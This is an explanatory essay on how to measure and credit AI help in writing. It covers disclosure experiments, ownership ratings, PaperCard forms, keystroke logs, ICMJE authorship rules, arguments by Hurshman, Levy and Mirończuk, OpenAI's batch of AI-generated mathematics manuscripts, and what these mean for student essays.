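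Readers and writers also judge the same help differently. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* reports an experiment in which 727 people each considered one imaginary text, as either its reader or its writer. Those in the writer's position were much less likely to think the writer needed to disclose using AI. The writer's effort made no detectable difference. Readers thought disclosure less necessary if the writer had steered the AI towards a definite plan, but writers did not. Readers seem to care who directed the work, which is closer to intellectual contribution than hours or word counts are.

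### Whether a text feels like one's own

Researchers also ask writers about *perceived ownership*, or how far they feel a text is their own. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am the author of the text" from one to seven. They also rated statements about whether AI had contributed to the core ideas, structure and wording. This second set of ratings is more useful for working out who did what, because a writer could feel like the author of a text and still report that AI had supplied its main idea.

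Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight to write a short essay on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over those likely to lead to jobs. One group had no AI, one could send a chatbot up to three prompts and got short, general answers, and one had unlimited access. Five students in the limited group would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two in the unlimited group. Two university writing consultants gave the groups almost identical marks.

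In a group of eight, 62.5% is five students and 25% is two. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The other six students in the unlimited group were unsure. They may have doubted that they had done the thinking, but they may also have worried about breaking a rule. The limited chatbot was also told to encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the number of prompts may not have caused the gap. Christenson and colleagues call their study a pilot, and its main use is to suggest a larger experiment.

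Feelings of ownership can also change for reasons that have little to do with who did the thinking. He and colleagues cite research in which people felt more ownership when the AI's suggestions appeared in a sidebar instead of within their text. They also describe an experiment with postcards to friends, in which people didn't think they had authored the AI-written text but were still less likely to declare help from AI than help from a person.

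Readers also cannot correct the writer's account just by looking at the text. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 professional writers produced short passages with tools based on GPT-4. Thirty keen readers could not distinguish these passages from the writers' unaided work. The writers themselves thought the authenticity of their work depended mostly on the process and experience of making it.

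### Naming the steps instead

Another approach is to record which steps the AI did without calculating a total share. *PaperCard for Reporting Machine Assistance in Academic Writing* (Cho, Cho and Cho, 2023) proposes a short form that authors attach to a research paper. The form covers the AI model, the date, risks such as plagiarism, and the kinds of help the authors used. The nine kinds, roughly in the order of the writing process, are key ideas, answering the research question, outline, original content, related work, drafting, editing, proofreading and advice.

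One research team's card describing its use of AI reports that ChatGPT wrote some of the content of several sections from the team's detailed outlines, and that the team then edited it heavily. This is more informative than a figure such as 60%, because it separates the planning from the prose.

The table shows three of these measures for the four versions of the abolition essay. The *φ* scores are rough guesses based on the averages that Amin and colleagues found for news articles.

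| Version of the essay | Share of final words the student typed | *φ* | Kinds of help on a PaperCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Spelling checker | Nearly all | Doesn't apply | Proofreading |
| (b) AI grammar correction, pasted back | None | About 0.85 | Proofreading |
| (c) AI outline, student's own sentences | All | Doesn't apply | Answering, outline |
| (d) AI draft, lightly edited | Very few | About 0.5 | Answering, outline, original content |

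The word count ranks (c) far above (b), although the student in (b) worked out her own argument and the student in (c) did not. *φ* gives (b) a sensible score, but it can't score (c), because no prompt produced the essay. It also gives the student in (d) about half the credit for a prompt that was her teacher's question. Only the card shows that AI supplied the answer in both (c) and (d).

The card has weaknesses. Cho and colleagues count drafting among the kinds of help that mostly affect style, as long as the author supplied the content, but Leila found the gap in her argument only while drafting. "Outline" covers both a student who accepted the AI's first suggestion and one who compared three and rebuilt the best. Above all, the card relies on authors to remember what they did and report it honestly.

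### What a log records and what it misses

Writing logs reduce the need to rely on memory. For *NIRVANA*, 77 American college students used an editor with ChatGPT built in to write an essay about automation. The editor recorded every keystroke, deletion, paste and conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers used these records to calculate not only the share of typed words but also the student's share of all words added or deleted during the session.

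Suppose a student types 400 words, deletes them all and pastes in a 450-word version that ChatGPT has rewritten. By the first measure, none of the final words are hers. By the second, she typed or deleted 800 of the 1,250 words added or removed, so she scores 0.64. Her score reflects the draft she wrote, which can't be seen in the finished essay. But a student who pasted in three AI essays of the same length and deleted two would score 0.4 without writing anything.

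The researchers used the two measures to sort the students into four groups:

- 37 "Lead Authors", who wrote nearly all of their final text;
- 15 "Collaborators", whose essays were a fairly even mixture;
- 14 "Vibe Writers", who pasted in almost everything;
- 11 "Drafters", who wrote their own text and then replaced most of it with ChatGPT's.

Lead Authors felt more ownership of their essays than Collaborators or Vibe Writers did. One Lead Author had pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, taken ideas from its answer and then written the essay without further help. Both measures gave similar results for this student and for those who had thought of everything themselves, and the researchers could see the difference only by reading the student's conversation with ChatGPT. One Collaborator had adopted the position ChatGPT chose and made small edits to its draft. Two of the researchers, who teach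 writing-intensive courses, found this case more worrying than the word "collaborator" suggests.

*Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes several newer tools that aim to bring such records into ordinary writing. Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay the session. Humanly records activity and AI help in its own editor and turns each session into a certificate. DraftMarks shows readers traces of the revisions and where individual phrases came from. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs every AI suggestion that the writer accepts, which gives an estimate of how much of the final draft came from AI. *IRIS* (2026) instead arranges keystrokes into a version history so that writers can reflect on how they work.

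An ordinary document history can leave out a lot of detail. Christenson and colleagues used the one in Google Docs and found that it captured only major revisions, so they couldn't follow changes to individual sentences.

Even a complete log covers only what happens inside the software. If a student gets an essay from a chatbot on her phone and types it out, the log will record typed words. Her typing might be suspiciously smooth, but a student copying out her own handwritten draft might type just as smoothly. The log also omits a friend's suggestion for the thesis or a book that changed the student's mind.

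Logs are still better evidence than a finished essay, because they rule out some accounts of how a student wrote it and because faking a log takes more effort than pasting in a text. But as Amin and colleagues note, records of the writing process don't by themselves show how much each contribution was worth. When Leila noticed the gap in her argument, a log would have recorded a pause and then two deleted sentences, just as it would have if she had stopped to read a chatbot's criticism on her phone.

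## Can someone who did not write the words be the author?

A complete log might show that Leila supplied a thesis and an AI wrote the sentences, but somebody would still have to decide whether that makes her the author. Researchers have long faced a similar question, because many of them put their names on papers they did not write. In 2021 the journal *Anaesthesia* published a paper on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 15,000 authors, most of whom can't have written any of it.

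If those people are authors, a scientist who gives an AI her ideas and has it write the paper may be an author too. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) defends this view. Porsdam Mann also co-wrote the calculator comparison with Voinea.

### Two professors

Hurshman and colleagues imagine two professors, Smith and Jones, who each run a large research grant. Smith asks Charlie, a junior researcher she employs, to draft a paper, and gives him the basic thesis, a rough structure and some citations. She criticises his draft and he revises it. She then checks the argument, the citations and whether the paper adds anything to the field, and signs as senior author, who is usually listed last. Jones does exactly the same, but with an LLM instead of Charlie. She submits the paper under her name alone, with a statement of what the AI did.

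The argument is short:

1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. If Smith counts as one, Jones must count as one too.
3. So Jones is an author of hers.

Few medical researchers would deny the first premise, since many of them work as Smith does. The second premise depends on the two professors having done the same work. Hurshman and colleagues suppose that both gave the same instructions, received the same draft and asked for the same changes, and that only their assistants differed. Anyone who says Jones is not an author would then have to say the same of Smith and of many scientists like her.

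On this view, someone who uses AI to write a paper is its author only if they supply the idea, supervise the drafting, engage critically with the content, vet the result and vouch for it. Hurshman and colleagues leave open whether researchers should work this way, and accept that journals may have good reasons to discourage it.

### What medical journals require

Their conditions closely follow the widely accepted rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which ICMJE (2026) last updated in January. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

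1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Smith and Jones can qualify under the second criterion because it accepts either drafting or critical review. Writing assistance alone doesn't make anyone an author, and neither does raising money or generally supervising a research group. A medical writer who only turns someone else's findings into prose belongs in the acknowledgements. These rules put intellectual contribution above wording, much as critics of the calculator comparison do.

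ICMJE rules out chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, gives the same reason. An LLM could suggest the hypothesis, analyse the data and write every sentence, and still not qualify as an author. Authors must disclose such help in the cover letter and in the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added this year, also makes people responsible for crediting any sources that the AI used without attribution.

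### An author, or the only author?

Hurshman and colleagues' argument shows at most that Jones is *an* author. Her paper has only one name on it, and readers usually take a single name to mean that one person did all the intellectual work. Smith's paper has two names, so readers know that she shared the work. The human Charlie turned Smith's rough structure into an argument by choosing examples, dealing with objections and deciding how strongly to put each claim. In Jones's paper, the LLM made those choices and Jones approved them.

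Hurshman and colleagues concede that Jones has probably contributed less than someone who writes a whole paper alone, and say she should disclose the AI's part to avoid misleading readers. They also note that the two professors get different rewards for identical work, since Smith is listed last, after Charlie, while Jones is both first and last. They think this is a practical reason to list the LLM as an author, but they don't commit to a policy. *Doing ethics with AI* (Earp, 2025), a talk by one of the four, discusses whether an LLM can play a role like a junior author's.

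A person either qualifies as an author or doesn't, but intellectual contribution comes in degrees. Jones can therefore be the author even if the AI did a good deal of the thinking. The senior-author argument likens the AI to a junior author, a role nobody would consider giving a calculator, so it is compatible with the case against the calculator comparison.

Another objection is that junior researchers lose mentoring, and perhaps their jobs, if professors replace them with LLMs. Hurshman and colleagues reply that this is a reason to protect junior posts but does not make Jones any less an author. They add that researchers at poorer institutions, who can't afford an assistant like Charlie, might benefit from using an LLM instead.

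Another objection draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, which requires a speaker to intend an audience to understand something. An LLM probably intends nothing, so perhaps nobody wrote Jones's paper. The reply is that Jones supplies the intention when she adopts the text as what she wants to say. That seems right for someone who has read the text closely, just as a manager can mean what a letter says even though an assistant drafted it, but it is much less plausible for someone who has only skimmed the text.

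*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated parts of their work. Participants found it less morally acceptable to delegate to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected the results to be less accurate. Nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the work, so they had to guess how careful the researcher had been.

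### Ghost authors

Ghost authorship usually means that someone, often a paid writer, contributed substantially to a paper without being named on it. Anwar (2026), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, argues that researchers who hide an LLM's substantial contribution to a manuscript are doing the same thing. He sorts uses of AI into three categories. Authors generally don't need to disclose proofreading and rephrasing. They may have AI write whole sections, or a complete draft from their notes, only if they fully disclose this and verify the result. They may not use it to fabricate data, manipulate figures or write code for a novel analysis.

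Anwar's charge doesn't apply to Jones, who disclosed her use of AI and checked its output, but it does apply to a professor who works the same way without disclosing it. Such professors may be common, because disclosure is rare. Mirończuk cites a study in which about 70% of the journals examined had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 disclosed any use. The figure rose to 0.43% by early 2025, still far below the likely level of use.

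Undisclosed AI writing is only partly comparable to human ghost authorship. When editors discover a human ghost author, COPE suggests adding the missing name, but they can't do this for an AI. An AI also loses nothing by being left out. The harm falls mainly on readers, who believe that a person worked out what they are reading, and disclosing the AI's role can repair much of it.

Anwar also proposes a "humanity test", under which authors must be able to verify, reproduce and take accountability for what the AI generated. A reader asked how anyone could reproduce it when the same prompt gives a different answer each time. Anwar replied that a person who creates computer code but can't reproduce it in front of you fails the test. Smith might fail too, because she may be unable to redo a statistical analysis that Charlie did for her. Anwar's ban on AI-written analysis code also seems too strict,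 since researchers can test code. Mirończuk asks them to review it and compare its results with reference data.

### Must an author answer for the whole paper?

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper but questions whether this should rule it out as an author, since many human authors can't either. A specialist may have analysed the data from one hospital with little understanding of the hypothesis. In the largest projects, nobody understands both the overall finding and every part that supports it. Some sciences also rely on computer models developed over so many years that no one can now fully account for them.

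ICMJE might only mean that authors must be able to get problems investigated. Levy replies that a research coordinator who had contributed no ideas could do that. In an earlier blog post, *AI Authorship* (2024), he called it arbitrary to hold machines to a standard that journals don't get people to meet.

His paper sets out three possible rules. The last column of the table applies them to Jones.

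| Rule | Specialist on a huge medical study | LLM that contributed ideas | Professor Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substantial intellectual contribution is enough | Author | Author | Author |
| Every author must answer for the whole paper | Not an author | Not an author | Author, if she can vouch for all of it |
| Authors must answer for their own contribution | Author | Not an author | Author, but nobody answers for the LLM's part |

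Levy considers the last rule the closest to current practice, and it works well for large teams, where each part of the paper has a person who can answer for it. But in Jones's paper, no one answers for the LLM's part. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that Jones may have to vouch for everything herself, which would make her in some ways more of an author than Smith. Part of the reason is that an LLM may invent a citation, while Smith can hope that her Charlie won't. But even if LLMs stopped making mistakes, Jones's LLM still couldn't answer for its work.

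Mirończuk addresses this by developing Levy's last rule. He argues that authors need *authorial warrant*, the capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim within their contribution, including those an AI shaped. They can't defend a claim just by saying the model produced it.

Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a researcher uses the AI's output as a basis for a choice or judgement. Suppose a historian asks an LLM for books on abolition. The delegation is routine if she assesses each book herself and also searches elsewhere, but cognitive if she relies on the list to decide which historians matter. Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation if the researcher checks the result in a suitable way, for example by considering other interpretations. The researcher need not be able to produce the result from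 scratch.

Being able to explain the paper is a better standard for Jones than final approval. If a reviewer asks why her paper dismisses an objection in two sentences, she has to be able to give the reason, even though the LLM wrote the sentences. A statement saying which model she used and for what can't show that she can do so, so Mirończuk would rather institutions asked people to explain their work. He presents this as a proposal, and nobody has tested how well it would work.

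### Seven hundred papers, mostly from one prompt each

Jones gave her LLM a thesis, a structure and citations. People can now get a research paper by giving an AI much less. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. A person edited the write-up of one result, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

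OpenAI's staff contributed something to the conception of the work by choosing the problems. But the problems already existed, and a person who asks a model to settle an open conjecture may not know whether it is true, whereas Jones knew what her paper would argue. The prompt for a mathematics paper was more like the teacher's question in version (d) of the abolition essay, which the student pasted in to get a thesis.

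At a week per manuscript, critically reviewing all 722 would have taken one mathematician almost fourteen years, or fifty mathematicians about fourteen weeks. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. A Lean check can establish that a theorem is true without anyone following the argument, so it can replace a reviewer's search for errors, but it doesn't give anyone the understanding that Mirończuk requires.

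OpenAI did better on accountability. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company announced the withdrawal the day after releasing the manuscripts and attributed it to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI has also promised to fix problems in the results that lack a Lean version and to keep earlier versions public.

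So OpenAI could approve these papers and answer for them, as the third and fourth criteria require, though its staff had done little to meet the first two. The company had taken a similar position on earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It argued that if people put their names to a proof that came wholly from an AI, they would give a false picture of what the AI had done and of what human thinkers do, but it still took responsibility for the proofs being correct. Levy's examples were of authors who contribute to a paper but cannot answer for all of it, whereas OpenAI answered for papers whose arguments its staff had not supplied.

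There is a separate dispute about whose name should go on such papers. A paper from OpenAI in May, which solved a famous problem of Paul Erdős's about distances between points, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. A blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that people shouldn't single out those who worked at the end of the process. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) agrees with him about this paper but expects harder cases. Calculator manufacturers have never had such a claim to authorship, because calculators don't supply a paper's argument.

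The senior-author analogy passes this test because it doesn't make authors of people who only typed a prompt. A professor who gave a junior researcher a well-known problem and did nothing else wouldn't qualify as an author under ICMJE's rules either. Some of these manuscripts may therefore have no human author, though mathematicians can still use a correct proof whoever or whatever found it. A mathematician who studied one of the manuscripts until she could explain every step would have warrant for its claims. Warrant is necessary for authorship, but it isn't enough, because she still wouldn't have discovered the proof.

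Readers need to know what the person asked the AI for to judge most cases like these. Anwar wants researchers to disclose their prompts whenever an AI has generated substantial content. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

### Does the analogy work for a student?

Suppose Leila does everything that Jones did. She decides that petitions made abolition popular but that abolition became law only after a wartime ban. She gives an AI this thesis, an outline and her sources, criticises its draft, has it revised, checks every date and declares what she did. Hurshman and colleagues say that this kind of authorship doesn't require a senior post. Leila might conclude that the essay is hers and deserves full marks.

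If Leila had given her thesis and outline to a classmate, corrected the essay he wrote, and had him make the changes, she would have done everything that Smith did. But few teachers would mark the essay as her own work. The argument's second premise, that directing an AI is as good as directing a person, may well hold in a classroom. The first premise fails there, because a teacher who wants to see whether Leila can write a history essay can't accept one that she directed somebody else to write.

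Journals and schools need to know different things. ICMJE's criteria determine who gets credit for a paper, and who answers for it, when other people may rely on its findings. Leila writes her essay to build and show her own ability, and nobody will rely on it. Hurshman and colleagues allow for such differences. They accept that AI may conflict more deeply with authorship in poetry and literary prose, where finding the words is one of the most important parts of the work. They also set aside the worry that students won't learn to write or think.

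University rules are similar. According to an article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, students can break the university's rules by claiming AI-generated text as solely their own, even if they have verified it. Declaring the AI's help would address that problem, but it wouldn't settle what mark Leila should get.

Smith can probably also tell a weak argument from a strong one in Charlie's draft because she has written and read many papers, an ability Leila may lack. Hurshman and colleagues admit that reliance on AI might erode this ability, but reply that structured use of AI can bring large gains in learning. They cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan. TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found* reports that the publisher has since retracted it because of discrepancies. Better evidence, such as the Middlebury experiment,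 still suggests that the effect depends on how students use AI, but the reply is weaker without the meta-analysis.

Mirończuk's standard, authorial warrant, suits students better, because a teacher can ask Leila to explain and defend her essay without AI. He suggests making this an explicit criterion at each stage of a project. But the standard doesn't require people to be able to produce the work from scratch, which is often what a teacher wants students to learn.

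Doctoral students fall between Leila and Jones, since a thesis should both add to knowledge and show that the candidate can do research. Mironczuk recommends that people still learning their field try the work themselves before they turn to AI. He cites an experiment on creative problem-solving in which people who used ChatGPT freely did better only while they had it. Those who first produced their own ideas and then used ChatGPT to develop them did best on a later task without it.

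Schools could also decide that directing an AI is worth teaching, as the College Board did with graphing calculators. A teacher could give the whole class the same AI draft on abolition and grade only what each student writes in the margins.
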